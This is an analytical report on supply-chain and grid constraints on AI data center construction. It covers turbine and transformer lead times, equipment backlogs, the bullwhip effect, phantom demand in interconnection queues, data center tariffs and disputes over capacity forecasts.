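| Transformers and generators, worldwide | over 3 years | November 2026 | upper end (McKinsey) | Mint |
| Gas turbines | almost 5 years | 2025 | average (Wood Mackenzie) | The Vanguard USA |
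| Large gas turbines | over 5 years | March 2026 | expert's estimate (EPRI) | The Vanguard USA |
| Smaller gas turbines | 18–36 months | March 2026 | range (EPRI) | The Vanguard USA |
| Gas turbines | 7 years | late 2025 | maximum | DOE |

Figures from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research organization, suggest that Wood Mackenzie's average wait for turbines mostly reflects large machines. If small turbines arrive within three years, a sample with an average wait of almost five years probably includes few of them.

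Orders and prices are more recent evidence on grid equipment than the 2025 survey, but they are mixed. GE Vernova's orders for its electrification division fell 9% in the third quarter of 2026, according to finanzen.at's *GE Vernova's Orders Jumped 96%* (2026). But the company expects the fourth quarter to be the division's largest of the year for orders, and its prices on new orders to rise by a high single-digit percentage in 2026. Siemens Energy's grid equipment orders rose 14.5% in the year to September, as *Bir yılda 4,1 milyar Euro net kâr! Siemens Energy rekor kırdı* reports. One weak quarter at one company is weak evidence that the bottleneck is easing while prices are still rising.

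### How long is the turbine queue?

Customers worldwide ordered 846 gas turbines in 2025, up from 399 in 2024, according to EPRI. The total capacity ordered rose from 58.2 GW to 100.3 GW. Market analysis presented at the Oak Ridge workshop gives a similar 103 GW for 2025. The average capacity of the turbines ordered fell from about 146 MW to 119 MW, so buyers seem to have turned partly to smaller machines, which arrive sooner.

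GE Vernova reports the largest backlog. Its firm orders and slot reservations (places held in the production schedule before an order is made) totaled 122 GW at the end of September 2026, according to Boursorama's *GE Vernova : réaction glaciale de Wall Street malgré de solides résultats*, up from 62 GW a year earlier (GE Vernova, 2025). In mid-2026, Siemens Energy had a backlog of 69 GW, and Mitsubishi had one of 35 GW for large turbines (Jaffe, 2026).

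The queue relation from earlier, backlog divided by yearly output, gives a surprisingly long wait for GE Vernova. Jaffe reports that the company shipped 3 GW in a quarter, or 12 GW at a yearly rate:

122 GW ÷ 12 GW per year ≈ 10 years

GE Vernova's own schedule is about half as long, with deliveries running into 2031. The relation overestimates the wait because the company plans to raise its output to 30 GW a year by 2030. If yearly output rose in equal steps, to 16.5 GW in 2027, 21 in 2028, 25.5 in 2029 and 30 in 2030, the company would ship 96 GW by the end of 2030, including 3 GW in the last quarter of 2026. It would finish shipping the remaining 26 GW around November 2031, about five years after the date of the backlog figure. If the whole expansion came a year late, the last of these turbines would ship about seven months later, in mid-2032.

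The wait will therefore be five years only if the factory expansion succeeds. Forecasters should follow quarterly shipments as well as the backlog, because shipments that stay near 3 GW would be an early sign that the promised dates will slip.

The turbine queue will start to shrink only when new contracts fall below shipments, and new contracts are still several times higher. GE Vernova's contracted total rose by 21 GW in the last quarter of 2025, then by 17, 16 and 6 GW in the first three quarters of 2026. The 6 GW increase may not signal a slowdown, since MarketBeat reports that the company expects another 15–20 GW of contracts in the fourth quarter. Its chief executive, Scott Strazik, said order timing was uneven.

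Wood Mackenzie forecast in February 2026 that turbine waits would start to fall by 2027 as new factory capacity opened, but GE Vernova's plans imply longer waits. In December 2026 it was still selling slots for 2030, about four years ahead. It expects to be effectively sold out through 2032 by the end of 2027, so a customer who ordered then would wait at least five years. Both could be right if other manufacturers expand faster, or if GE Vernova's customers are choosing late slots.

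Backlogs measured in money are harder to convert into waiting times. Siemens Energy's entire backlog was €164 billion in November 2026, and its yearly revenue was €44.2 billion, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *4,1 Milliarden Euro*. Dividing the backlog by revenue gives 3.7 years, but the backlog combines turbines with grid equipment and wind power.

### When does a wait delay a data center?

A long wait delays a data center only if the equipment arrives after everything else is ready. Suppose a building takes two years (104 weeks) and needs one large power transformer. Leaving aside installation and testing, the site can open in week:

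max(building time, transformer wait − head start)

The head start is the number of weeks between ordering the transformer and starting construction. If the developer orders a 128-week transformer on the day construction begins, the finished building has no power for 24 weeks. Ordering it a year earlier means it arrives in week 76 of construction and sits in storage for 28 weeks, and the site opens on time.

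| Wait for the equipment | Opening if ordered at the start | Opening if ordered a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 128 weeks (average transformer) | week 128, 24 weeks late | week 104, on time |
| 208 weeks (longest transformer wait) | week 208, 2 years late | week 156, 1 year late |
| 260 weeks (large turbine) | week 260, 3 years late | week 208, 2 years late |

A developer can justify paying for a transformer long before it needs one, because waiting for it can leave expensive chips idle. Newkirk and colleagues estimate that 100,000 idle chips cost $2.1 billion a year. That implies a loss of about $970 million over 24 weeks, assuming the chips have arrived and would otherwise be running. pv magazine reports that some companies now pay a premium for production slots before they have settled on a site.

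Similarly, Chevron ordered seven large turbines from GE Vernova about two years before it signed a contract to supply a Microsoft data center in West Texas, according to Global Data Center Hub. Chevron signed in June 2026 and expects first power in 2028. If it had ordered the turbines only after signing, a five-year wait would have delayed first power to 2031.

The same quoted wait can mean a long delay for one developer and none for another. If the average transformer wait rose from 128 to 156 weeks, the developer who ordered at the start would lose another 28 weeks, while the one who ordered a year earlier would still open on time. To predict delays, a forecaster needs to know how early developers order.

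Early ordering also lengthens the queue. If a factory makes 40 transformers a year and normally receives 40 orders, it will receive 80 in one year if all its customers start ordering a year earlier. The backlog grows by 40 and the wait by a year, although no one needs more transformers. Part of a rise in quoted waits may therefore reflect customers reacting to earlier rises.

### The Johns Hopkins scenarios

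Yao and Dvorkin, of Johns Hopkins University, model whether the United States can get enough grid equipment through 2030. They convert projected growth in power generation and demand into equipment needs. Power passes through several transformers on its way to a customer, so the model's ratios for generation, transmission and distribution total 5.67 gigavolt-amperes (GVA, the unit of transformer capacity) per gigawatt. They then add replacements for aging equipment, multiply by the tons of copper, steel and other materials needed per GVA, and compare the result with the materials likely to reach equipment makers.

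| Scenario for 2030 | Transformer shortfall | Shortfall in all grid equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline growth | none | 16.0% |
| High growth | 14.5% | 28.5% |
| High growth, better use of existing transformers | 5.0% | 22.3% |
| High growth, trade disruption | 25.0% | 36.2% |

The trade disruption scenario cuts material supplies from less predictable trading partners by 70%. The transformer column covers only the grid's own transformers, and the model counts those at data centers separately. The last column includes both, along with power converters, vehicle chargers and the uninterruptible power supplies that protect servers from outages. Tuddenham gives the totals for high growth and trade disruption, rounded to 30% and 36%, as shortfalls in equipment other than transformers, but the high-growth shortfall without grid transformers is about 78% (162 of 208 GVA).

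These results come from scenarios. Yao and Dvorkin say they are not forecasts and don't assign a probability to high growth or to a trade disruption. Their model also shows no shortage in 2025 or 2026, when customers were already waiting more than two years. Wood Mackenzie estimated a 30% deficit in power transformers for 2025, according to Energy Central's *Grid transformers face significant supply deficits, says Wood Mackenzie*. The disagreement is understandable because Yao and Dvorkin use materials as a proxy for supply and leave out factory capacity and production times, which can keep customers waiting two years even when a factory has plenty of copper.

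In the model, shortages begin in 2027, when copper runs out. That date depends heavily on the demand projection, because the equipment needed in the baseline nearly doubles from 254 GVA in 2026 to 504 GVA in 2027. The model also leaves out price responses. Transformer makers could outbid some other users of copper, much as AI chip designers can outbid phone makers for logic wafers.

The results for data centers are especially hard to interpret. Even in the baseline, data centers get 40% fewer transformers than they need in 2030. But the model allocates scarce materials to grid transformers first, then to power generation equipment, and to data centers and vehicle chargers last. Dvorkin expects that in actual sales, transformers will go first to "whoever can pay the highest premium". Because idle chips are expensive, that will often be a data center developer, so utilities may bear more of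 the shortage than they do in the model. Data centers would still be affected, because a utility short of transformers takes longer to connect them.

### RAND's vulnerability indicator

RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* (2026) covers a wider range of equipment. A November brief on the study describes an inventory of 220 components. Of these, 113 are for the grid (61 for generation and 52 for transmission) and 107 are for the data center site, including 44 for backup power.

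RAND gives each critical component a vulnerability score based on measures that include how concentrated its suppliers are, how many importers there are, how much trade volumes fluctuate, and whether imports are declining. Generation equipment generally scored worse than transmission equipment in 2025. Gas and steam turbines are among the most vulnerable generation components, and large power transformers are among the most vulnerable transmission components. The scores roughly match the waits, which are about twice as long for large turbines as for transformers.

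A high score indicates fragility more than a current shortage. A component with only two suppliers can stay vulnerable for years while every order arrives on time. Falling imports could mean either that foreign supply is shrinking or that domestic factories have replaced it. Customs categories are also coarse. The one RAND used for geothermal wells covers drilling and production platforms. The indicator is more useful for judging where a disruption would do the most damage than for predicting when one will happen.

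RAND estimates that, in a set of threat scenarios, disruptions to important generation components would leave the United States with about 7% to 31% less available net generating capacity in 2030 than it would have without additional delays.

The range is conditional on a disruption happening, so it is not a confidence interval. A forecast also needs a probability for each scenario. A forecaster who gave the worst case a 10% chance, the mildest a 30% chance and no disruption a 60% chance would expect a loss of 5.2% (0.1 × 31 + 0.3 × 7). Raising the worst case to 30% and lowering no disruption to 40% would increase the expected loss to 11.4%. Two such forecasters would disagree mostly about trade policy and conflict, which the study doesn't try to predict.

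### Can developers get around the queue?

The most popular way around a slow grid connection is to generate power on site. RAND finds that this can avoid some problems with permits, grid connections and transmission, but still depends on scarce equipment. An on-site gas plant needs turbines from the same manufacturers that supply the utilities. RAND's list of on-site equipment also includes transformers, cables and switchboards, so a data center that never connects to the grid may still have to wait for them.

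SoftBank has contracted to buy just under 8 GW of equipment from GE Vernova for one site in Ohio, about eight months of GE Vernova's recent output. MarketBeat reports that shipments won't increase materially until 2028 and 2029. On-site power projects this large therefore lengthen the turbine queue for other buyers, including utilities that want to add power to the grid.

Using batteries avoids the wait for turbines, but batteries have their own supply risks. In RAND's scenarios, disruptions to battery components reduce effective on-site generating capacity by about 8% by 2030. That is near the low end of the range of reductions for grid generation, but the two figures come from different scenarios and don't show that batteries are safer overall.

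Wood Mackenzie expected imports to supply about 80% of US power transformers in 2025. *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*, by the advocacy group Coalition for Prosperous America, reports that US imports of transformers, switchgear and lithium-ion batteries rose from $33.2 billion in 2020 to $77.1 billion in 2025. Some of that increase is inflation, since transformer prices rose by roughly 80% over five years. Relying on imports exposes buyers to changes in trade policy. In August 2026, the White House declared a national emergency over threats from foreign-made electrical equipment in the US power system.

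pv magazine reports that some buyers are using refurbished transformers, which can serve until new ones arrive. Yao and Dvorkin describe refurbishment as rare in practice, so it probably can't make up much of the shortfall soon. Recycling the core steel is even harder, because ordinary remelting destroys its magnetic properties.

Using existing transformers more intensively looks more promising in Yao and Dvorkin's model. Dynamic rating adjusts a transformer's permitted load to its actual operating conditions instead of using a fixed limit. Yao and Dvorkin assume, but do not show, that it reduces the need for new transformers by 10%. In the model, this cuts the transformer shortfall under high growth from 14.5% to 5.0%, but the shortages of other equipment barely change.

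Smaller gas turbines may be the most practical option for a developer that needs power within three years, because their wait of 18 to 36 months is close to the time it takes to build a data center. They remain practical only while most buyers still want larger turbines. The wait for small turbines should lengthen as more data centers switch to them, so it is a better early warning of bottlenecks in on-site power than the five-year wait for large ones.

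## How much of the recorded demand is real?

Equipment backlogs count everything buyers have asked for, including things they don't need. Buyers over-order mostly when they expect a shortage. They order early, and some also place the same order with two suppliers and cancel the slower one, or request grid connections at several sites when they plan to build at one. *Behavioral Causes of Demand Amplification in Supply* credits Mitchell with describing the habit in 1924 among retailers whose manufacturers could fill only part of their orders.

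Suppose a factory can make 100 transformers a year, two utilities need 100 each, and the factory divides its output in proportion to orders. If both order what they need, each gets 50 a year. If one orders 200, it gets 67 and the other gets 33. If the other then orders 200 as well, each gets 50 again, but the factory now has orders for 400 transformers. Its backlog implies a four-year wait, although two years of output would meet the actual need. If either utility alone cut its order back to 100, its share would fall to 33.

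### The bullwhip effect

Rationing is one cause of the bullwhip effect, in which a company's orders to its supplier vary more than its own sales, and the distortion grows at each step up the supply chain. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) identifies four causes: buyers read a surge in sales as a sign of more to come, exaggerate their needs when they expect rationing, batch their orders to save on the cost of placing each one, and stock up when prices are low. In the paper's idealized case, where none of these causes is present, a buyer's orders exactly match its sales.

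Lee and colleagues show that even perfectly rational buyers distort their orders, so orders from sophisticated customers may not reflect real demand. Earlier researchers had attributed the distortion to human error, because players in a classroom supply-chain game tend to forget what they have already ordered.

Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, put a lower bound on the distortion that forecasting and lead times cause:

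variance of orders ÷ variance of demand ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

L is the lead time, and p is the number of past periods the buyer averages to forecast demand. Each period, the buyer orders enough to bring its stock plus outstanding orders up to a target that covers forecast demand over the lead time.

Suppose the buyer averages the past 12 months, the lead time is 4 months, and sales jump by 12 units in one month. The average rises by 1, so the target rises by 4. The buyer orders 16 extra units, 12 to replace what it sold and 4 to reach the new target. A year later, the jump drops out of the average and the buyer orders 4 fewer units than it sells. In general, each extra unit of demand adds 1 + L/p to the next order and subtracts L/p from a later one. If one month's demand is unrelated to the next month's, the variance ratio is (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)², which expands to the formula.

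| Lead time (L) | Periods averaged (p) | Variance ratio | Typical swing in orders compared with demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 1.9 | 1.4 times |
| 10 | 12 | 4.1 | 2.0 times |

The ratio compares variances, not volumes, so a ratio of 4.1 doesn't mean that buyers order four times what they need. The last column gives the square root of the ratio, which is easier to interpret.

A lasting rise in demand can be even more misleading than a brief one. If monthly sales rise permanently by 12 units and the lead time is 10 months, the buyer orders 22 extra units a month for a year and then 12 extra. The supplier sees monthly orders fall by 10 units after that year, even though sales have not fallen.

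The model has one buyer, one supplier and a constant lead time (Michna, Disney and Nielsen, 2017, *The impact of stochastic lead times on the bullwhip effect*). Its result is a lower bound because buyers also have to estimate the size of their forecast errors, which makes their orders vary more. The ratio also depends on how L is defined. *deepbullwhip* (Arief, 2026) defines L as the lead time plus one ordering period, so a four-month delivery time gives L = 5 and a ratio of 2.2.

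The formula assumes that the supplier always delivers on time, so it leaves out rationing and fits shortages badly. It can also give unrealistic ratios when applied to the long waits for electrical equipment. A 128-week transformer wait and a 12-week average give a ratio of about 250, but no sensible utility would project more than two years of demand from 12 weeks of data. With a 128-week average, the ratio is 5. Better forecasting limits the effect further. In the version by Lee and colleagues, buyers forecast optimally, and the ratio stays below 3 however long the lead time if half of any deviation in demand carries over to the next period.

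The effect compounds across the stages of a supply chain. If each of four stages triples the variance, it ends up 81 times as large. Arief simulated a four-stage chip supply chain and found 427-fold amplification, but the severity of the effect differed by a factor of 155 between artificial demand and real semiconductor sales, so simulated magnitudes are a poor guide to real markets.

Direct measurements of rationing are rarer. *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect* uses transactions from a chain of 73 stores for 3,251 products over 1,370 days. When the supplier ran short, the stores rushed to build up their own stocks, which raised measures of the bullwhip effect by 6–19%. The increase is modest, but buyers probably have a stronger motive to stockpile when a shortage lasts years and leaves billions of dollars' worth of chips idle.

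### Cisco's vanishing backlog

The best-known case of duplicate ordering involves Cisco, which makes routers and switches. In 2000, its customers grew tired of waiting and ordered the same equipment from several distributors, according to Material Handling & Logistics. Cisco stockpiled components, hired workers and helped its contract manufacturers buy more parts. Then customers canceled the duplicates, few new orders came in, and the backlog disappeared.

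In April 2001, Cisco (2001) told investors to expect a charge of about $2.5 billion for excess inventory. The actual charge was $2.25 billion, and Cisco later recovered $187 million of it, mainly by settling purchase commitments for less than it had expected. Cisco said in its annual report that it had stocked up on certain components because they had long lead times. By July it had spent $329 million of its reserve on settling purchase commitments and $194 million on inventory that it scrapped or sold. Large commitments like Nvidia's $390 billion therefore reflect the buyer's expectations, which can be wrong.

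It is unclear how much of Cisco's backlog was phantom demand. The company blamed a sudden drop in demand. Stanford professor Erica Plambeck told Material Handling & Logistics that Cisco's losses would have been much smaller if managers had recognized the double orders. Both explanations are plausible. CFO magazine reports that Nortel, Lucent, Corning and JDS Uniphase also took huge write-downs, which suggests that real demand fell across the industry, although their customers may have double-ordered as well.

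Cisco's order book gave little warning of the write-down. Its finance chief, Larry Carter, said demand had exceeded expectations through most of 2000. Sales still rose 18% in the fiscal year of the write-down. But the Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that danger signs had been accumulating for nearly a year, as the internet startups that bought from Cisco's customers collapsed. The equivalent warning sign today would be GPUs sitting idle at cloud companies while chip backlogs kept growing.

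### How many queued power plants get built?

Interconnection queues offer better evidence on phantom demand, because grid operators record what happens to each request. The longest records are for power plants. Of the capacity that developers asked to connect to US grids between 2000 and 2020, 13% was operating by the end of 2025 and 75% had been withdrawn, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures reported by the American Public Power Association. Even after developers sign a connection agreement, more than 40% withdraw.

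The completion rate depends on the type of plant. An earlier Berkeley Lab study of grid connection requests from 2000 to 2018 found that 14% of proposed solar projects came online, compared with 32% of gas plants, according to PV Tech's *80% of energy projects withdraw from ‘inefficient’ US grid queues*.

Phantom projects can also stay in a queue for a year and a half before many of them leave at once. In one group of requests studied by PJM (2026), those that withdrew had spent an average of 536 days in the process. Withdrawals rose at the points where developers had to decide whether to continue, and they withdrew 83 requests in the six months after the second of these decisions, compared with 32 in the six months after the studies began.

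A shrinking queue is hard to interpret. US generator queues peaked at nearly 2,600 GW at the end of 2023 and had fallen to 2,061 GW two years later. Wilson (2026), in *US interconnection queue reforms make impact as withdrawn capacity tops 1.8 TW*, credits much of the decline to stricter queue rules, especially in California, New York and PJM's region. But Interconnection.fyi's *Check out the Latest LBNL Queued Up Data* attributes part of the 2025 withdrawals to tax changes, which can end serious projects as easily as speculative ones. Meanwhile, the queued capacity of gas plants, which have a better completion record, grew 86% in 2025.

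The 13% is not a reliable estimate for data centers. A solar developer may drop out because a grid upgrade costs more than its electricity sales can repay, while the same upgrade is a small part of the cost of a large data center. But developers can ask several utilities to supply the same planned data center. Most data center requests are also too recent to have a meaningful completion rate, whereas the power plants in the Berkeley Lab figures had at least five years to get built.

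Texas has the most extreme data center queue. In April 2026, its grid operator, ERCOT, was assessing more than 410 GW of large-load requests, over 87% of them from data centers, while the state's record demand is about 85 GW. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), published by SemiAnalysis, gives these figures and classifies 311 GW as phantom. S&P Global (2026) cites a forecast that Texas data centers will need 13.5 GW of utility power in 2026. If only 13% of the queue materialized, it would still be about 53 GW, or four times that forecast, so even a heavy discount can leave an implausibly high number.

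A new Texas law, Senate Bill 6, requires developers to show that they control a site, accept cuts to their power in some circumstances, and pay at least $100,000 for a study. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that speculative filings then slowed. The minimum fee is less than a thousandth of one percent of the cost of a one-gigawatt data center, so the other conditions probably matter more to well-funded developers.

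### What happened when AEP Ohio asked for commitments

By the summer of 2025, the utility AEP Ohio had stopped accepting new data center requests because it already had 50 interested customers wanting 30 GW, according to E&E News' *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*. The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026) gives the utility's recent peak demand for all its Ohio customers as 8–10.5 GW.

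PUCO (2025), the state's utility regulator, ordered a special tariff for data centers on 9 July, and AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* gives its starting date as 23 July. It applies to new data centers of 25 MW or more. The law firm Vorys lists the main requirements:

- Customers pay each month for up to 85% of the capacity they contract for, even if they use less. The previous maximum was 65%.
- Customers without strong credit ratings and large cash reserves have to post more collateral.
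- Contracts run for at least eight years after a period of up to four years in which the customer increases its use.

Suppose a developer needs one 500 MW site but has requested three. If it signed contracts for all three, it could owe monthly charges on 850 MW at the two sites it doesn't need (2 × 85% × 500 MW). Before the tariff, it could keep all three options just by staying on the utility's list.

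AEP Ohio told the regulator in February 2026 that developers had signed contracts for 5,642 MW under the tariff, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*. That is 19% of the original 30 GW.

The remaining 81% is probably an upper estimate of the phantom share. Some serious developers may have moved to another state or chosen to generate their own power rather than accept the terms, and their demand would then appear elsewhere. The two totals also aren't directly comparable, because the 30 GW was expressions of interest and the 5.6 GW is contracts. Many of the developers who expressed interest might never have signed under the old tariff either.

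A few days before the letter, after AEP Ohio had cut its forecast to 13 GW, the Ohio Manufacturers' Association said the forecast was still at least 3.3 GW too high, according to Energy Central's *Manufacturers say AEP Ohio still inflating data center demand after halving forecast*. The association argued that the utility was treating speculative requests as guaranteed demand because of the 85% minimum. The association's members help pay for grid expansion, so they have an interest in low forecasts.

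The association has a point about the minimum charge, which guarantees revenue but not electricity use. A rich company might pay for capacity it may never need, just to keep it from competitors. AEP Ohio's data center contracts, including those signed under older rules, total nearly 18 GW, far above its peak demand for all customers. Its parent company, AEP (2025), told PJM that 77% of its large-load projects through 2030 had contracts requiring payment whether or not the customer uses the power, and the other 23% had letters of agreement. This breakdown is more useful than the total because a forecaster can discount each kind of commitment separately.

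### Was half of 2026 capacity really delayed?

Announcements have the same problem as grid requests, and a dispute over one set of figures shows how hard it is to correct. In early 2026, Sightline Climate (2026) estimated that 30–50% of the data center capacity due worldwide that year would not open on time. News reports have since put the capacity due in 2026 at either 16 GW or 12 GW, but the two totals cover different areas.

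| Capacity due in 2026 | World | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Total | at least 16 GW | about 12 GW |
| Under construction | about 5 GW | about 5 GW |
| Announced only | about 11 GW | about 7 GW |

Two of the US figures come from Sightline's data, as reported by Bloomberg and repeated by Knuhtsen and colleagues. The third, 7 GW, is the difference between them. The amount under construction is about the same in both columns because most of it is in the United States, as Latitude Media (2026) notes.

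Sightline's figures are hard to reconcile. If 30–50% of the 16 GW is late, 8–11 GW opens on time, which is 3–6 GW more than was under construction. A site that hadn't been started by then would normally miss its planned opening date. Either the delay estimate was too optimistic or some "announced" projects were further along than the data showed.

Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that Sightline's data missed a lot of construction. They say the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction. The figures may not be comparable, since Sightline's 5 GW covers only sites due in 2026, and they don't say whether their figure does. A stronger criticism is that Sightline took unrealistic opening dates at face value, so some of the delays it counted reflect developers' announcements more than the pace of construction. One developer announced a 5 GW campus, with 300 MW to open in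 2026, but satellite images show no physical progress. Another advertised a 2026 opening while it was still looking for customers.

By contrast, Knuhtsen and colleagues reported in June 2026 that their forecast for North American capacity at the end of the year had changed over six months by only about 1% for sites the big cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for sites they rent. But a forecast can be stable without being accurate, and SemiAnalysis, which sells this one, competes with Sightline and so has an interest in calling rival figures worthless. Knuhtsen and colleagues also describe their prediction of 1.7 GW for the cloud company CoreWeave at the end of 2026 as a success, but in June they could show only that it matched the company's own guidance.

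Of 110 projects due in 2025, 26% were late, and developers quietly changed the dates of another 10%, according to Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026). These results are firmer than Sightline's forecast for 2026, which was roughly in line with them.

Both firms' figures date from the first half of 2026, so they can't show what had opened by late that year. Counting how many of Sightline's 140 or so projects opened on time would test its delay estimate. The figure that matters for AI compute is the number of gigawatts opened worldwide, including at sites missing from Sightline's list.

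Other counts also show a large gap between plans and construction. The disclosed US pipeline grew from 93 GW at the end of 2024 to 241 GW a year later, but only about a third of it was under active development, according to Wood Mackenzie figures in T&D World's *U.S. Data Center Development Faces New Challenges Amid Slowing Growth* (2026). Developers added 25 GW in the last quarter of 2025, half as much as in the previous quarter. Because about two-thirds of the pipeline was inactive, this slowdown could reflect less speculation rather than a loss of future capacity.

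A fall in construction does not necessarily mean that demand is weak. *Data center boom hits late-2025 slowdown* (Construction Owners, 2026) reports that North American capacity under construction fell nearly 6% in the second half of 2025 compared with a year earlier, while only 1.4% of existing space was vacant. Weak demand would normally raise vacancy, so a shortage of power or equipment is a better explanation. Completed projects may also account for part of the decline, since total supply grew 36% and finished buildings drop out of the construction count.

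### Watching sites from above

Satellite images can show whether a company's schedule is plausible. In March 2025, the developer of a New Jersey data center for the cloud company Nebius planned to have 100 MW ready by the end of the year. The shell went up very quickly, but an image from 15 December showed workers still installing the cooling units for the second 25 MW. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that only about 25 MW was running then. In Denton, Texas, an October image showed several Core Scientific buildings without cooling units, two months before the company was supposed to finish delivering 250 MW across its sites.

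The New Jersey case also shows how tracking rules can fail. Epoch AI's 150-day rule for finished roofs makes an exception for missing cooling or power equipment, which mattered more here than the rule itself. A finished roof is weak evidence of progress on the electrical work inside. Visible cooling units are better evidence, but they show how much heat a building could remove, not how many chips are running. Conversions of existing buildings, such as the warehouse that xAI turned into its Colossus 1 data center, can also go unnoticed in images because no new shell appears.

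Permits and regulatory filings can give earlier warnings. Oracle told investors in June 2026 that it expected to deliver a New Mexico campus in the first half of 2027. The campus depended on gas from a new pipeline due to open in August 2026. But in March the state had refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and in May federal regulators had opened a full review. These decisions had already made the August date impossible when Oracle spoke. Knuhtsen and colleagues now forecast first power in 2029.

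Permits are also an imperfect measure of demand, because companies apply for more than they build, change designs after approval, and file under the names of subsidiaries. In New Mexico, Oracle withdrew its applications for gas turbines and applied for fuel cells instead. Someone counting withdrawn applications would have recorded a cancellation, although the project was still going ahead.

### From announcement to electricity

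Evidence becomes more reliable as a developer spends more money, but it also gives less warning.

| Evidence | What the developer has committed | Approximate notice before opening |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | nothing binding | can be over 4 years |
| Grid connection request | a study fee | several years |
| Contract with a minimum charge | years of payments | several years |
| Equipment deposit | often 10–15% for on-site power | 1–5 years |
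| Construction under way | much of the building cost | up to 12–18 months |
| Finished roof | most of the building cost | about 5 months |
| Energized capacity | nearly the full cost | none |

Knuhtsen and colleagues consider a project less speculative once it has at least two, and preferably all three, of secured land, a defined source of power, and approved permits. They also argue that canceled data centers do little harm to equipment makers, because most never ordered anything and the next buyer takes any slot that opens up. This suggests that equipment backlogs contain less phantom demand than grid queues.

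Deposits don't eliminate duplicate orders, though. Idle chips are so expensive that a developer might reasonably pay a 10% deposit on a second set of generators as insurance.

A forecaster can count each project once, at its most advanced stage, and apply a separate on-time completion rate to each stage. Suppose a region has 10 GW that developers have only announced, 3 GW under contract and 2 GW under construction. With illustrative rates of 10%, 50% and 90%, the forecaster would expect 4.3 GW (1 + 1.5 + 1.8) of the headline 15 GW to be completed on time.

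Capex guidance, a company's public forecast of its capital spending, is a separate check on whether anyone plans to pay for the announced capacity. At Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt, the 241 GW US pipeline would cost about $10.6 trillion. If developers' budgets and the money they can borrow total much less than that over the planned building period, many of the projects can't go ahead on schedule, whatever their grid status.

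Guidance is weaker as a measure of how much capacity will open, because it rises with prices, as purchase commitments do. A company with a budget of $88 billion could build 2 GW at $44 billion per gigawatt. If more expensive memory raises the cost to $54 billion per gigawatt, the company can build only 1.8 GW, even if it increases its budget by 10% to $97 billion. Companies also spend in stages, on land and buildings first and most of the chips later, so part of this year's budget pays for capacity that opens next year or later.

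Companies can revise guidance quickly, too. When Cisco announced its restructuring in April 2001, it cited capital spending problems across the networking industry. If several large cloud companies cut their guidance, that would be a more serious warning than many canceled announcements, because it would reduce orders that suppliers had expected to fill.

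## What do disputes over grid access and building sites show?

A developer with money and equipment still needs permission to draw power from the grid and to build on its chosen site. Disputes over these permissions often become public years before a data center is due to open, so they could serve as early signals. But they range from a town meeting about noise to a freeze on large connections across Texas, so counting them tells us little.

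### How a large load gets power

| Step | What happens | Typical dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The developer tells the utility where, when and how much power it wants | Is the project real? |
| Study | Engineers simulate the grid with the new load to see which equipment would overload | Who goes first? |
| Upgrade | The utility builds lines and substations | Who pays? |
| Contract | The customer posts collateral and agrees to minimum charges | Who pays if it uses less than planned? |
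| Energization | The utility switches on the connection, often in stages | Who loses power first in a shortage? |

Utilities usually want a contract before they build, so the middle steps overlap. Zoning votes and environmental permitting happen at the same time, and a developer can lose a vote or be denied a permit even after securing power.

The argument over who pays arises because utilities recover from other customers the costs that a data center doesn't cover. Suppose a utility builds lines for a 300 MW data center and needs to recover $30 million a year, or $100,000 per megawatt. If the data center uses only 100 MW and pays only for what it uses, it covers $10 million and other customers pay the remaining $20 million. With an 85% minimum charge like AEP Ohio's, the data center pays for 255 MW, or $25.5 million, and other customers pay $4.5 million.

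For an AI developer, losing power occasionally matters much less than getting it late. At Newkirk and colleagues' $2.40 per chip-hour, a site with 100,000 chips would lose $12 million if the grid operator cut its power, known as curtailment, for 50 hours in a year. Waiting a year for the connection would cost $2.1 billion. The $12 million excludes the cost of restarting interrupted training runs, but most developers should still be willing to accept some curtailment in return for an earlier connection. Disputes over curtailment are therefore a weaker sign of slower growth than disputes over who connects first.

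### Who pays?

States control what retail customers pay, so most cost disputes go to state regulators and legislatures. South Dakota's governor signed two laws in March 2026 that require large data centers to cover infrastructure costs, according to Data Center Watch, a 10a Labs project that tracks opposition to data centers. *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Virginia makes the largest cloud companies pay for transmission that only their projects need. In Louisiana, the utility Entergy claims that Meta's payments for 7 GW of power will save other customers $20 billion over 20 years.

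Texas is considering a standard contract for large loads. According to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, customers would pay the full cost of their connection facilities, make nonrefundable contributions to transmission facilities, and owe minimum charges based on their contracted peak demand. ERCOT, the state's grid operator, could also give a customer's capacity to someone else in specified circumstances. This power could have the most effect on phantom demand, because customers would find it harder to keep a connection they don't use.

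These rules rarely threaten a well-funded AI project. At Epoch AI's figure of $44 billion per gigawatt, the 300 MW data center in the example costs about $13 billion, so a grid charge of $30 million a year is a minor expense. The rules mostly discourage speculative requests, and this can shorten the queue for everyone else. A forecaster who counted every new tariff as an obstacle to AI compute would sometimes get the direction of the effect wrong.

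### Who connects first, and who loses power first?

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power markets. On 18 June 2026 it ordered six regional grid operators to justify their rules for large loads or propose new ones. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) lists the five issues FERC raised:

- clearer application and study processes
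- protection for other customers from the cost of upgrades
- rules for data centers built beside power plants
- flexible service for customers that can reduce their use on request
- joint studies of generators and the loads near them

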